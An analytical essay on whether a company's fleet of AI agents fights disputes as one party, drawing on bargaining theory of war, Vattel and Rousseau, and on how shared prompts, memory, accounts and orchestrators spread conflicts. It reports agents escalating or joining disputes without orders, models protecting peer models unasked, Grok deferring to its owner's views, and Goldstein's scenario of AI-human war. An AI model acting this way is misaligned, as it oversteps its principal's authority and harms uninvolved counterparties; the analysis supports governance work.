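# Does a fleet of AI agents deployed by one principal fight as a single party?

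## Principals, fleets and the assumption that each side is one actor

An AI agent is a software system, today usually built around a large language model, that works on a task by repeatedly planning a step, acting and observing the result. Companies run such agents in growing numbers. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes how these agents increasingly meet the agents of suppliers, customers and partners. When a company with hundreds of agents has a dispute with an outsider, all of its agents might join in, as a state's armed forces do in a war, or one agent might fight while the rest carry on trading.

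Suppose two companies, A and B, each run many agents, and these agents meet in 50 separate dealings. Some are purchases, some give one company access to the other's data, and some involve agents from both companies working on shared code. Under one data contract, A complains that B delivered an incomplete feed and refuses to pay, while B insists on payment. The companies are now in a dispute, but their other 49 dealings are going well.

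Researchers already study single dealings of this kind. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 2,500 recorded runs in which agents working for different people or organisations negotiated contracts, traded and built software together. Each agent had its own documents, credentials and instructions, which the others could not see. But each run had only one task, so a quarrel could not spread to other dealings, as it could between A and B, who have 49 others.

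An agent's *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. This could be the *operator*, which deploys the agent and gives it its tasks, or the *developer*, which trained the underlying model. Here it is usually the operator, so A is the principal of its own agents even if it rents the model from a developer that also supplies B. A principal's *fleet* is all the agents it deploys, whatever their tasks. A *counterparty* is an outside person, firm or agent that members of the fleet deal with.

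A can, at least on paper, instruct or stop any agent in its own fleet. Reid and colleagues use the term "singular governance" for this arrangement, in which one organisation governs every agent in the system. A has no such authority over B's agents. *MPAC* (2026), a proposal for a coordination protocol, notes that the designers of two common agent protocols assumed a single principal who owns and answers for every agent involved. When two principals share a code base, neither has authority over the other's agent, and the agents may overwrite each other's work without anyone noticing.

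A *dispute* is a disagreement over a contested good, which the parties may settle or fight over. A *belligerent* is a party to a costly conflict, whether or not it is armed. A and B can fight by withholding payment, revoking access, sabotaging shared code or going to court. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses "conflict" about as broadly, to include lawsuits, wars and any other outcome between parties with partly opposed interests that could have been better for someone without being worse for anyone.

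### The bargaining model of war

That definition comes close to how political scientists now think about war. They reason that because fighting is wasteful, there must be some settlement both sides would have preferred, and they try to explain why the two sides missed it. *Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan, 2025) describes how this view, from the mid-1990s onwards, displaced an older one in which war required only that one side wanted something enough to fight for it. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) turned the newer view into a small model.

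Suppose A and B are in dispute over a sum of 100. If they fight, A has a 60% chance of winning all of it, and fighting costs each side 10. Fighting is therefore worth an average of 60 − 10 = 50 to A and 40 − 10 = 30 to B. A should accept any settlement that gives it more than 50, and B should accept any that leaves it more than 30, which means A gets less than 70. Any division that gives A between 50 and 70 is therefore better for both than a fight. If A gets 60, for instance, each side is 10 better off.

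In general, let the prize be 1, let *p* be A's chance of winning, and let *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> be the two sides' costs of fighting. Both sides prefer a settlement to fighting if A's share is between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>, which is called the *bargaining range*. Its width is the sum of the costs, whichever side is stronger. If each side's cost is 10% of the prize and A's chance of winning rises to 80%, the range moves up to between 70% and 90% of the prize but keeps the same width. A stronger side gets a better settlement, but its strength does not by itself make a fight more likely.

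The result requires that there be a true probability of victory, that neither side enjoy gambling for its own sake, and that the prize be divisible. Fearon considers divisibility a smaller obstacle than it looks, since parties can make up for a prize that can't be split evenly with a payment or a concession on another issue. The argument isn't limited to war. Fearon notes that it parallels economists' work on lawsuits, where the puzzle is why litigants go to trial when a settlement would save both of them the expense.

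So why does anyone fight? Fearon finds two explanations that stand up.

One is private information that a side has reason to lie about. Suppose that B has seen server logs that A has not, and puts its own chance of winning at 70%. B now wants at least 70 − 10 = 60, while A still wants at least 50, so their demands exceed the 100 there is to share. B could tell A about the logs, but A has little reason to believe a bare claim, because B would gain just as much by making it without any such evidence. In Fearon's model, announcements that a side can make without giving anything up do not change the risk of war. Agents may not help much here, since in the runs that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied, no agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim.

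A may also knowingly risk a fight. Suppose A thinks there is a 75% chance that fighting would cost B 30 and a 25% chance that it would cost B only 10. B would concede up to 90 if its cost is high, but only up to 70 if its cost is low. If A demands 70, it is certain to get 70. If A demands 90, it has a 75% chance of getting 90 and a 25% chance of a fight worth 50 to it, for an average of 80. A therefore does better to demand 90 and accept a 25% chance of a fight that both sides would rather have avoided.

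The other explanation is inability to commit: both sides can see a good settlement, but one of them would gain by breaking it later. This can happen when whoever strikes first has an advantage. Suppose A would win 75% of the time if it moved first, say by locking B out of the shared systems, and 45% of the time if B moved first. If fighting loses each side 10, A can expect 75 − 10 = 65 from moving first and will do so unless a settlement gives it at least that much. B can expect 55 − 10 = 45 from moving first, so it will do so if A gets more than 55. No division satisfies both, although many would leave both better off than fighting. A coming shift in power has a similar effect, because the side that is growing stronger cannot commit to not reopening the deal later. Fearon ties these problems to anarchy, the absence of anyone to enforce agreements between states. Companies have courts and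 contracts, so the problem should affect them less, except where a breach is hard to prove, as when an agent answers a little more slowly than it could.

### One decision-maker on each side

Every quantity in the model belongs to a whole side. A has one cost of fighting and one estimate of its chances, and when A accepts a settlement the dispute ends. Fearon acknowledges this in the article's first footnote, where he writes that "rational unitary-actor explanations" would be a more accurate, though cumbersome, name for its subject. He also sets aside cases where leaders enjoy the benefits of a war while the population bears the costs, though he thinks they are very important in practice. Later he discusses leaders who make a threat believable by exposing themselves to punishment at home if they back down. He remarks that this falls outside a purely unitary framework, because such a leader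 is an agent acting for a principal.

*Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory* (Lake 2010) examines the outbreak of the Iraq War and concludes that the theory neglects domestic interest groups, which helped bring the war about. According to Lake and Wan, much of the later research keeps the bargaining framework but looks inside the state, at the incentives of leaders and of the elites who advise them. Political scientists treat the single actor as a simplifying assumption and drop it when it hinders their analysis.

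Agents in a fleet can also have different incentives from their principal, which can make a settlement harder to reach. Suppose the agent in charge of A's data contract may decide for itself whether to escalate, and A scores it on that contract alone. Fighting costs A 10, but 8 of that falls on staff time and other business, and only 2 counts against the agent's own results. The agent will therefore hold out for 58, where A would have settled for anything above 50. The range of settlements both sides would accept shrinks from 20 to 12, although nobody at A chose to narrow it. It also becomes harder to compensate a side for giving up a prize that can't be divided. A discount on a purchase could compensate B for giving way on the data contract, but only if somebody on A's side has authority over both dealings.

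Software agents can be given identical goals, which human officials never have, but Hammond and colleagues show that such agents can still fail to act together. They expect agents with exactly the same objective to appear most often where one principal deploys several of them. In one of their experiments, two copies of GPT-3.5 had to clear the road for an emergency vehicle in simulated traffic. The researchers had trained one copy on American driving conventions, in which drivers yield to the right, and the other on Indian ones, in which they yield to the left. The pair failed in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without the special training failed in 2 of 40. Each copy had correctly followed its own convention, and a purchasing agent and a coding agent with different instructions could fail in the same way. GPT-3.5 is a very old model, though, and a newer pair with time to talk might well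 resolve the conflict.

### Goldstein's claim

Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, takes the opposite view, or at least one that makes all of this look secondary. Goldstein applies the bargaining model to a conflict between humanity and AI systems of broadly human ability, and argues that both kinds of failure are especially likely there. People find AI capabilities hard to measure, so the two sides may well disagree about who would win. Those capabilities also keep growing, so humans could not count on a bargain made today. Goldstein expresses the losses from war as the fraction of the prize that fighting destroys. If a fight between A and B destroyed 20 of the 100, A could expect 48 from it and B 32, and the range would run from 48 to 68, nearly the same as before.

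Goldstein argues that the lack of a government would not prevent AI systems from waging war as a side. They might form one, or they could fight with loose coordination, as guerrillas do in civil wars. The AI side might be one superintelligent agent, a swarm of identical weaker agents acting in concert, or a union, company or government of different AIs bound by agreements. Goldstein intends the same analysis to cover all these cases, arguing that the structure of the agents matters less than the structure of the game they are playing.

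Goldstein had in mind AI systems at odds with humanity, not a company's purchasing agents. Still, a fleet is about as close to a swarm or a union as anything now running. We need to test whether the claim carries over to fleets. If it does, B can treat A's fleet as one opponent without asking how A has organised it.

The claim is more a choice of scale than a finding, because the paper does not compare how a swarm and a single agent fight. It leaves out leaders and interest groups on the ground that nobody can forecast what they will want in a future war. That is reasonable for forecasting, but the reason is weaker for a fleet, because the operator writes the agents' instructions, grants their permissions and can look both up.

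The claim is also partly right. A settlement is possible only if whoever decides for A prefers it to fighting, and bluffing and broken promises can ruin it in the ways Fearon described. But the two-sided model leaves out how far the fight extends and who can end it.

Suppose that each of the other 49 dealings is worth 2 to each company over the length of the quarrel. If the fight stays inside the data contract, it costs each side 10. If the fleets stop all their dealings with each other, it costs each side 10 + 98 = 108. Fighting is then worth 60 − 108 = −48 to A and −68 to B, so both would do better under any division of the 100. A fleet that fights as a single party therefore gives both companies more reason to settle. Economists know the same deterrent from firms that compete in several markets at once. But if bargaining fails anyway, the two companies together lose 216 instead of 20.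 Fleet-wide fights therefore do more damage overall unless they are about eleven times rarer than confined ones.

Whether a fight stays limited depends partly on what each side expects. Goldstein models the choice between limited and total war as a game in which each side does best to match the other. Each side gets 0.4 if both hold back, 0.1 if neither does, and nothing if it alone holds back. A line that both sides recognise without discussion, such as a coast, keeps such wars limited. Goldstein worries that humans and AI systems would share few such lines. For A and B, the boundary of the data contract is an obvious candidate, but it will hold only if the agents on both sides can see it and have no orders to cross it.

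In the model, the fight ends when A accepts 60. If A's fleet is one actor, one agreement with A makes all 50 dealings safe. If it is not, A's management may sign in good faith while an agent goes on withholding data, because its instructions still list B as hostile or because it has reasons of its own. If each of the 50 agents has a 99% chance of keeping to the settlement, independently of the others, the chance that all of them do is about 61%. Mediators face the same difficulty with armed movements that have several factions. With such a fleet, B faces a commitment problem even though nobody at A means to cheat, and it will offer less for a peace that A cannot be sure of delivering.

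## What it means for many agents to be one belligerent

A *unitary belligerent* is a collection that enters, conducts and ends a conflict as one party. A fleet that entered a conflict as one party fails to end it as one if its principal signs a settlement and one of its agents goes on withholding data. The definition combines five conditions: a common cause, a common decision to fight, coordinated action, common liability and a common peace. A nation at war usually meets most of them at once, so it's easy to miss that a group can meet some without the others.

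### Five conditions

AI agents have a *common cause* if their instructions or training direct them towards the same outcome. Suppose A has told each of its 50 agents to get lower prices from B. These agents have a common cause, but nobody has decided to fight, each agent haggles alone, B has no reason to punish one for another's haggling, and a price agreed with one does not bind the rest.

The two models in Hammond and colleagues' traffic experiment shared a goal but failed to act together, and larger groups can fail too. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents play a game in which each names a number and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate and did not know the size of their group. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten respond to "too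 low" by adding 5, the total rises by 50 and may overshoot, and then all ten lower their numbers together. With plain instructions, the groups showed little coordinated alignment.

There is a *common decision to fight* if one decision commits every member to hostilities. For example, five suppliers might vote to stop deliveries to a customer that pays unreliably. The vote is all they have in common. One wants its money, another wants to ruin the customer, and a third is glad of an excuse to sell elsewhere. Each stops when and how it likes, the customer can sue each only for its own breach, and each can settle separately.

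*Coordinated action* means that members adjust their actions to one another's. A's agents might use a shared log to take turns on B's server, so that one of them is always connected. They are working on unrelated tasks and nobody intends to harm B, but the server slows down and B suspects an attack. No agent has exceeded its quota, so B's terms of service give B no grounds to block any of them. If B persuades one agent to stay away, another takes the free slot.

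Under *common liability*, the enemy may strike any member over the quarrel, whatever that member has done. Suppose B blocks the range of network addresses that A's agents use, and an unrelated company rents addresses in the same range. That company's agents lose access too, although they have no stake or part in the quarrel. A settlement between A and B would not bind them, and might not get them unblocked if nobody remembers that they were blocked too.

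A *common peace* exists if one settlement binds everyone. Ten customers with separate complaints against B might agree to accept the ruling in a single test case, so that one judgment ends all ten disputes. They can do this even though one wants a refund, another a repair, and another a way out of its contract. Each customer decided for itself whether to sue and runs its own case, and B can countersue only those that owe it money.

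These cases are deliberately pure, and real parties tend to meet only some of the conditions. The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel describes one such mixture in *The Law of Nations* (1758). Full allies join a war with their whole strength and have the same friends and enemies, and their enemy may attack any of them (Book III). But each ally signs its own peace, though the alliance obliges them to negotiate together (Book IV). Full allies can therefore meet the first four conditions and fail the fifth.

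An ally that only sends a fixed number of troops, under an older defensive treaty, is much less involved. The enemy may fight those troops, but the ally's own territory stays neutral. Vattel's practical reason is that attacking the ally would bring its whole army into the war instead of a small contingent. The Dutch supplied the queen of Hungary with money and even troops, and France did not complain until those troops marched into Alsace. B would face a similar calculation if one of A's other agents had only passed the data agent a few files.

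### Three ways for a dispute to widen

The quarrel over the data contract could reach the rest of A's fleet through *downward spread*, in which the principal's dispute becomes its agents' dispute. This would happen if A's management decided that B was an adversary and rewrote the instructions of all 50 agents. Declarations of war once worked similarly, ordering subjects in general to break off dealings with the enemy and attack him, although by Vattel's time custom had reduced the order to securing enemy persons and goods that fell into a subject's hands.

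In *sideways spread*, other agents of the fleet take up one agent's dispute without an order from the principal. The purchasing agent might read in a shared record that B has cheated the data agent, and withhold its next purchase. Vattel describes a similar case in Genoa, where the inhabitants took up arms of their own accord and drove out the Austrians. He approves, because subjects in such a position can reasonably presume what their sovereign wants. An agent that guesses at A's wishes presumes in the same way, often with less evidence. It may also act for reasons unrelated to A. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that every model tested acted to protect another model without being asked, though protecting another model is different from joining its commercial dispute.

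*Upward attribution* occurs when someone treats an agent's act as the act of its principal. For example, the data agent locks B out of a shared folder, and B's lawyers write to A. Attribution has limits, and courts have tests for when it applies. Vattel held that the acts of subjects can break a peace treaty only so far as they can be attributed to the sovereign.

These routes can combine in a misleading way. If B blames A for the lockout and blocks all 50 agents in reply, B imposes common liability on them. The purchasing agent is now in a dispute, though nobody changed its instructions and it took no side. An observer who counted the agents in conflict with B would conclude that A's fleet fights as one, even though the agents may share neither a decision nor a plan.

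### Vattel and Rousseau on who the enemy is

Lawyers and philosophers have argued over whether a belligerent may treat the other side's civilians as opponents, and the same question arises for B and the purchasing agent. Most early jurists considered it settled. Dan Stigall, in the Lieber Institute's *The Rousseau-Portalis Doctrine* (2025), quotes the nineteenth-century jurist William Edward Hall, who wrote that the idea of separating individuals from their state in war was absent from international law for its first 170 years.

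Vattel keeps to that tradition. A sovereign acts in the nation's name, so when one sovereign declares war on another, the whole nation declares war on the other nation. All the subjects of one are then enemies of all the subjects of the other, including women and children, wherever they live.

Vattel then qualifies much of this. He denies that a state has the same rights against every class of enemy, or that every subject may fight. If two nations fought with their entire populations, he argues, the war could hardly end except with the destruction of one of them. Europeans had therefore adopted the custom that only troops carry on the war. Peasants who attack without orders can expect the enemy to hang them as robbers. In the terms used above, Vattel treats liability as shared by the whole nation but allows only those with orders to act.

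Rousseau argues in *The Social Contract* (1762) that war is a relation between states, and that individuals are enemies "only accidentally", as soldiers. He is attacking the doctrine that a victor may enslave the conquered because he could have killed them. He replies that the object of war is to defeat the hostile state, and that war gives no rights beyond those needed to do so. A state may kill the other side's defenders while they bear arms. Once they surrender, they are merely men again and nobody may kill them, so a victor has no right to demand their liberty in exchange for their lives.

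If B can win the quarrel over data without interfering with the purchasing agent, the quarrel does not justify interfering with it. This argument from necessity does not depend on Rousseau's more abstract argument that a state can have only states for enemies because no real relation can exist between things of different natures. The abstract argument is weak because states tax, employ and imprison people, and those are all real relations.

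Rousseau also thought the members of a state were connected. Three chapters later he writes that nobody can offend one member of a political body without attacking the body, or offend the body without the members resenting it. An injury to one member can therefore be an injury to the whole body, and the members can share the body's grievance, while the enemy has a right to retaliate only against the people who fight. Similarly, if every agent in a fleet records an injury to A and trusts B less because of it, B could still have a right to retaliate only against the agents that act on that grievance.

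The French jurist Portalis took up Rousseau's idea in 1800, in a speech opening a council that decided cases about captured ships, and it gradually entered the law. The second part of the Lieber Institute article traces the later history of the disagreement. The Lieber Code of 1863 contained both views. One article makes the citizen of a hostile country an enemy, and under the next, armies are to spare the unarmed citizen as far as the war allows. By the early twentieth century Lassa Oppenheim, an authority on international law, called the disagreement a dispute over terms without material consequences, since everybody agreed that peaceful civilians should keep their lives and liberty.

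The remaining dispute was mostly about property. The rules of land warfare came to restrict the seizure of private goods, as the French view required, while the rules of sea warfare continued to allow it, as the British preferred. The two camps also disagreed about trade between subjects of warring states. Oppenheim could treat these issues as minor because lives were at stake in other questions. But a conflict between A and B is almost entirely about property and trade, because they fight by withholding payments, revoking access and cancelling orders.

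### Testing both rules on the purchasing agent

Suppose A's purchasing agent buys server capacity from B every month. This is one of the 49 dealings that are going well, and the agent has no part in the dispute over data access.

Applied to fleets, Vattel's rule lets B treat every agent of A as an adversary once A opens a fight, though what B may do to each agent depends on its role. A's agents may act against B only on A's orders. B could therefore suspend the purchasing agent's account on the first day, but the agent could not retaliate on its own initiative. Under Rousseau's rule, B may act only against agents that take part in the fight, and only while they do so, so the purchasing agent's orders and B's deliveries would continue. Applied as harshly as possible, Vattel's rule would deprive both companies of the full value of their peaceful dealings.

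Rousseau's rule clearly does less damage, but B may be unable to apply it. Soldiers usually look different from shopkeepers, whereas B sees only the purchasing agent's account name and a stream of requests. A could also turn the agent into a combatant by adding one line to its instructions telling it to dispute every invoice, then delete the line an hour later. Rousseau's soldier regains his protection by laying down his arms, but this works less well for an agent that can resume fighting at any moment.

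It's not always obvious what counts as taking part, either. Vattel's test for goods is useful here. He treats things used only for war, such as artillery, as instruments of war, and things used equally at all times, such as provisions, as peaceful unless someone has set them aside for the war. The purchasing agent's regular monthly order is peaceful. But if the agent buys extra storage so that A can copy B's data before B cuts off the feed, it is helping A fight, even though the order may look ordinary.

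The choice between the rules depends largely on what B can check. If B can see what the purchasing agent is doing and why, Rousseau's rule spares both companies a pointless loss. If B can see only that the agent belongs to A, it is likely to fall back on ownership, which is Vattel's criterion. A therefore has good reason to make its peaceful agents easy to recognise. If A runs its whole fleet through one shared account, B has very little evidence for telling those agents from the rest.

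### Who may start the fight

Vattel gives a separate reason for reserving the right of war to the sovereign. If private citizens could use force against foreigners to settle their own grievances, he argues, any of them could involve the state in war. He says a citizen with a grievance must first apply to the foreign authorities and then, if they deny him justice, to his own sovereign.

The danger grows with the number of agents, as does the risk that one of them breaks a settlement. If each of A's 50 agents has a 1% chance of starting a fight in a given month, independently of the others, at least one will almost certainly do so within a year. An operator comfortable with the risk from any one agent may therefore be in conflict with someone almost all the time.

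The argument assumes that B will hold A responsible if one of A's agents attacks B without orders. Otherwise the attack does not involve A, and both Rousseau and Vattel allow for this. Rousseau calls a foreigner who robs or kills another prince's subjects without declaring war a brigand, not an enemy, and Vattel would have the injured side punish such people itself or demand justice from their sovereign. B could likewise block the offending agent and ask A to deal with it. But if B cannot tell whether the agent was acting on orders, it may well assume that it was.

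This argument is independent of Vattel's claim that all subjects are enemies. A could let only its management decide whether to fight and still insist, following Rousseau, that B leave the purchasing agent alone.

Reserving the decision on paper may not be enough. Vattel recounts that during a siege of Prague, a party of French grenadiers attacked without orders or officers, took a battery and disabled some of its guns. Their marshal reprimanded them in public but secretly had money distributed among them. A makes a similar mistake if it forbids its agents to escalate on their own but scores them only on the contracts they win, because an agent that wins a contract by escalating still gets credit for it.

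### When several agents count as one system

This assumes that there are many agents and one principal, but counting either is harder than it sounds. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, classify delegation by how many human parties hand over a task and how many AI systems receive it. In *single/single delegation* one party delegates to one system, and in *single/multi delegation* one party delegates to several. In *multi/single* and *multi/multi* delegation, several parties delegate to one system and to several systems, respectively.

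A's fleet looks like single/multi delegation if A is a single party. An institution counts as a single party if it is so well aligned and organised internally that an AI system could model it as one human. Critch and Krueger leave open how to tell when an institution meets this condition, and they warn that the creators of a powerful system may begin as one party and then split over how to use it. If A's sales department wants peace with B, its legal department wants to fight, and both write instructions for agents, the fleet will be divided no matter how well the agents cooperate.

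Critch and Krueger count AI systems as several if they run on physically or virtually separate units, with a lot of information flowing within each unit and relatively little between units. They call this *operational separation*. The purchasing agent and the data agent are two systems by this test if each does its own work and they exchange only an occasional message. Critch and Krueger advise against treating such units as a single agent, because that hides the problems of dividing responsibilities and of balancing each unit's autonomy against the functioning of the group. They add that it may sometimes be useful to see the same collection both as one agent and as several.

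In 2020, Critch and Krueger suggested studying groups of agents that serve one principal with a mathematical model called a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process. Each agent sees only part of the situation and chooses its own actions, but all of them receive the same reward. The agents therefore share a goal by construction, and the difficulty is getting them to coordinate. Critch and Krueger reviewed several ways to train such agents and found none that was universally effective. Agents can now write to each other in plain language, but sharing a goal is still different from coordinating their actions.

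A newer definition gives more weight to what the agents share. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as a team of agents, each with its own model and local state, together with shared resources, an environment and a system-wide state that records such things as task progress, shared results and failures. In a dispute, what that state records probably matters more than how much information flows between agents. Agents that are separate on Critch and Krueger's test could all read a four-word entry, "Stop dealing with B", and break off relations within seconds.

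Conversely, one tightly integrated system might handle both the server purchases and the data contract, and pay promptly under one while refusing to pay under the other, as a tenant may sue a landlord over the heating and still pay the rent. Whether a collection of agents is one system is therefore only weak evidence about whether it is one belligerent.

### Degrees of unity

Unity is also a matter of degree, and an operator can adjust it. Riedl ran two further versions of the guessing game, again with no communication between agents. Giving each agent a persona, with an occupation, a personality and values, produced stable differences between them. Adding an instruction to think about what the other agents might do also led them to complement one another in pursuit of the target. The game was small and the model is now old, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a commercial fleet.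 But an outsider facing those groups couldn't have seen the extra instruction, just as B can't see A's prompts.

A group can be united on some issues but not others. Swiss companies served in the French army under standing orders from home not to fight the Holy Roman Empire. Vattel tells of Daxelhoffer, a captain from Berne whose 200 men served as part of the French army until his general tried to make him cross the Rhine into the Empire. Daxelhoffer then broke his half-pike and marched his men home.

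The power to make peace can be divided in the same way. Vattel notes that the kings of England could conclude a treaty of peace but could not give away the crown's possessions or raise money without Parliament. He advises anyone who negotiates with such a ruler to have the treaty ratified by whoever can carry it out. The emperor Charles V neglected to do this when he made a treaty with his prisoner, Francis I of France. He released Francis before the French estates had ratified the treaty and Burgundy had accepted it, and so lost what his victory had gained him.

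B could make the same mistake with A. Suppose every payment by A's fleet goes through one account, which the finance director controls, while each of A's teams sets its own agents' permissions to copy and keep B's data. B then has one opponent on payment and needs only the finance director's signature, but it may have a dozen opponents on data. If the finance director promises that all copies will be deleted, B has little reason to rely on that promise until the teams have agreed to it.

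## How shared instructions and policies carry a dispute to every agent

A's dispute over the data feed affects the purchasing agent only if it changes what that agent reads, remembers or can do. A can change these for many agents at once through a shared system prompt, a policy file or block list, shared memory, shared accounts and budgets, or an orchestrating agent that assigns tasks.

### The system prompt

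A system prompt is text that a model receives before every task. If A's 50 agents share one, anyone with permission to edit it can add "Treat B as an adversary", and the purchasing agent will receive that line with its next task. The agent still has to interpret the line when it handles a server order, and it might cancel the order, negotiate harder or carry on as before.

One person can make such a change. In early 2025 somebody at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, added a line to the prompt of its chatbot Grok, telling it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), an xAI engineer blamed a recently hired employee, and the company removed the line after users pointed it out. Users could see the line because xAI lets them read Grok's prompts, whereas B could observe only how A's agents behave.

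Retired instructions can also return by accident. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, a software update on 7 July 2025 gave Grok a set of old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot. A could similarly restart a settled dispute with B by accidentally restoring last month's prompt. Deleting the offending line fixes the next task, but it doesn't reinstate orders already cancelled, and an agent in the middle of a long task may keep following the old text.

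### Policy files and block lists

*Memorix* (2026), a paper on agent memory, describes rule files that the software running an agent loads in full before work starts. A rule file in a subfolder takes effect only when the agent opens something in that folder. If A puts a rule against B in the top folder, every agent that works there will receive it, but the purchasing agent will probably never see the rule if A puts it in the data contract's folder.

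Ordinary software can enforce a block list, so no agent needs to interpret it. If A's payment system rejects every transfer to B, the purchasing agent cannot pay B for servers, whatever its view of the dispute. B sees an unpaid invoice and can't tell whether the agent refused to pay or was unable to.

These changes don't reach every agent at once. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, each session fetches central settings when it starts and then checks them hourly, but a session left open for weeks can lag behind a change. An end to the dispute would spread just as unevenly. If A takes B off the list at noon, some agents may resume payment within the hour while others go on refusing, and B may mistake the delay for bad faith.

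### Shared memory

When agents share memory, a dispute can spread without anyone issuing an instruction. A note from the data agent that B is not to be trusted can be enough to make the purchasing agent hold back payment. The dispute then spreads sideways between agents, but if A's management wrote the same note, it spreads downward.

Developers build shared stores so that agents will rely on one another's entries. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that starts work later in the day, retrieves an earlier design decision and does not contradict it. Relying on an entry causes problems when it was true only of the case it came from.

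Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, measured how much damage such entries can do. They had an agent built on GPT-4o, now an old model, serve several users from one shared store. In one example, a user explained that "last year" meant the past 12 months, and the agent later applied that definition for somebody who meant the calendar year. On tasks that the agent got right without the earlier entry, adding the entry changed the output in 57% to 71% of runs, depending on the dataset. The researchers chose entries and tasks that were likely to clash, so the rates in an ordinary store should be lower. But a note that B can't be trusted is likely to come up whenever an agent looks up B.

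*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, suggests that what an agent writes should never silently gain a wider scope when it enters a shared store. By that rule, the data agent's note would have to state that it concerned one feed under one contract.

Memory is probably the hardest of the five channels to reverse. Yang and colleagues rewrote entries before storage to remove local conventions. This cut the rate from 57% to 6% where the store held conversations, but only from 71% to 33% in a hospital database where the store also held program code. Deleting an entry later may not be enough either. Some agents in *PiSAs* (2026), a privacy benchmark, keep private notes alongside the common store, and only the agent that wrote a note can read it. If the purchasing agent has copied the warning about B into such a note, the warning will remain after A clears the common store.

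### Shared accounts and budgets

The dispute can affect the purchasing agent even if that agent reads nothing about it. Suppose all of A's agents draw on a prepaid balance of 100 with B. If B deducts the unpaid data bill from that balance, the next server order fails for lack of funds. A could also make the order fail by withdrawing the login its agents use for B's systems. Either way, the effect is immediate, and the party that cut off access has to restore it. If that was B, A cannot restore access by editing its own instructions.

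A may not realise how much its agents share. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) examined software for testing agents and found that separate browser sessions could use the same accounts and application database. Agents are separate only where their tools and infrastructure keep them separate, whatever the task labels suggest. For example, A's records may list 50 agents that B's server records as a single customer.

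### An orchestrating agent

An orchestrator is an agent that splits a goal into tasks and gives them to other agents. If A's management asks it to put pressure on B, it might change the purchasing agent's task from "order server capacity" to "order server capacity from anyone except B". The purchasing agent then takes part in the dispute by doing its next task, and may never learn that the dispute exists. For the agents to stop after A and B settle, the orchestrator has to learn of the settlement and reissue every task it altered, including any that agents have passed on to others.

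An orchestrator can also widen a quarrel by passing on a garbled account of it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers introduced faults into the messages between agents. Teams with a flat structure completed 53% of their tasks, because the evidence still got through by another route, while teams that passed messages along a chain or through a hierarchy completed about 3%. A purchasing agent that sees only its rewritten task has no other way to find out that the quarrel was only about data.

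The agent may not be inclined to ask, either. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports OpenAI's view that training models to work under an orchestrator was an important reason they came to defer to other agents.

### Orders and general rules

The order "Stop dealing with B" names both the opponent and the action. The general rule "Protect A's interests" can lead to the same action, but the purchasing agent must first learn of the quarrel, decide that it is relevant to server orders, and choose a hostile response. Suppose the chances of these three steps are 50%, 20% and 10%. Each of the 49 uninvolved agents then has a 1% chance of joining in, so an average of about 0.5 agents join. If A instead gives an order that 95% of agents follow, about 47 join. Recording the quarrel where every agent will read it raises the first chance to 100%, but under the general rule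 only about one agent joins on average.

A general rule does little to spread A's dispute with B if agents are unlikely to apply it to B, but its effects are harder to withdraw than those of an order that names B. A can cancel such an order when it settles with B. The general rule doesn't name B, so A has no line to delete and must tell its agents that B is no longer a threat.

Models sometimes adopt their owner's position without being instructed to. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes xAI's explanation of why Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions. When asked what it thought, the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion but that xAI had made it, so it searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. The Decoder noted that the system prompt contained no instruction to consider Musk's views. xAI responded to the behavior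 by adding an instruction to use independent analysis. Giving an opinion is very different from withholding payment, but an agent told that it works for A could look up A's position on B just as easily.

### When many agents misread the same rule

Suppose A has 1,000 agents and a rule against "assisting parties that act against the company". Each agent has a 2% chance of taking this as an instruction to obstruct B. If the agents err independently, about 20 of them will obstruct B, and the number will almost always fall between 10 and 30. The chance that half the fleet will do so is practically zero. A will have small, recurring problems with B, but it can correct the agents one at a time.

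If a single cause decides how all the agents read the rule, there is a 98% chance that none turns hostile and a 2% chance that nearly all do. The average is still 20 hostile agents, but B will occasionally face nearly 1,000 on the same day and could reasonably conclude that A ordered the attack.

Shared causes also make testing less informative. If the agents' errors are independent, testing 200 agents has a 98% chance of exposing at least one misreading. But if the reading depends on something all the agents see, such as the wording of B's latest notice, testing 200 agents on one notice amounts to a single trial, and A would learn more by testing one agent on 200 different notices.

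Real fleets should fall between these extremes. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) models such cases by assuming that all agents share one outcome with probability *ρ* and otherwise err independently. The chance that most of A's fleet turns hostile is then about *ρ* × 2%. Even if *ρ* is only 0.1, that chance is about 1 in 500.

Several experiments suggest the correlation between agents' errors can be high. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed its work to another. When both agents ran on the same small model, both failed in 90% of the tasks where at least one did. Using a different model for the second agent weakened the correlation, but choosing one from a different vendor did not weaken it further. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average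 correlation of 0.77 between their errors, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. So A can't count on a mixture of models to make its agents' errors independent.

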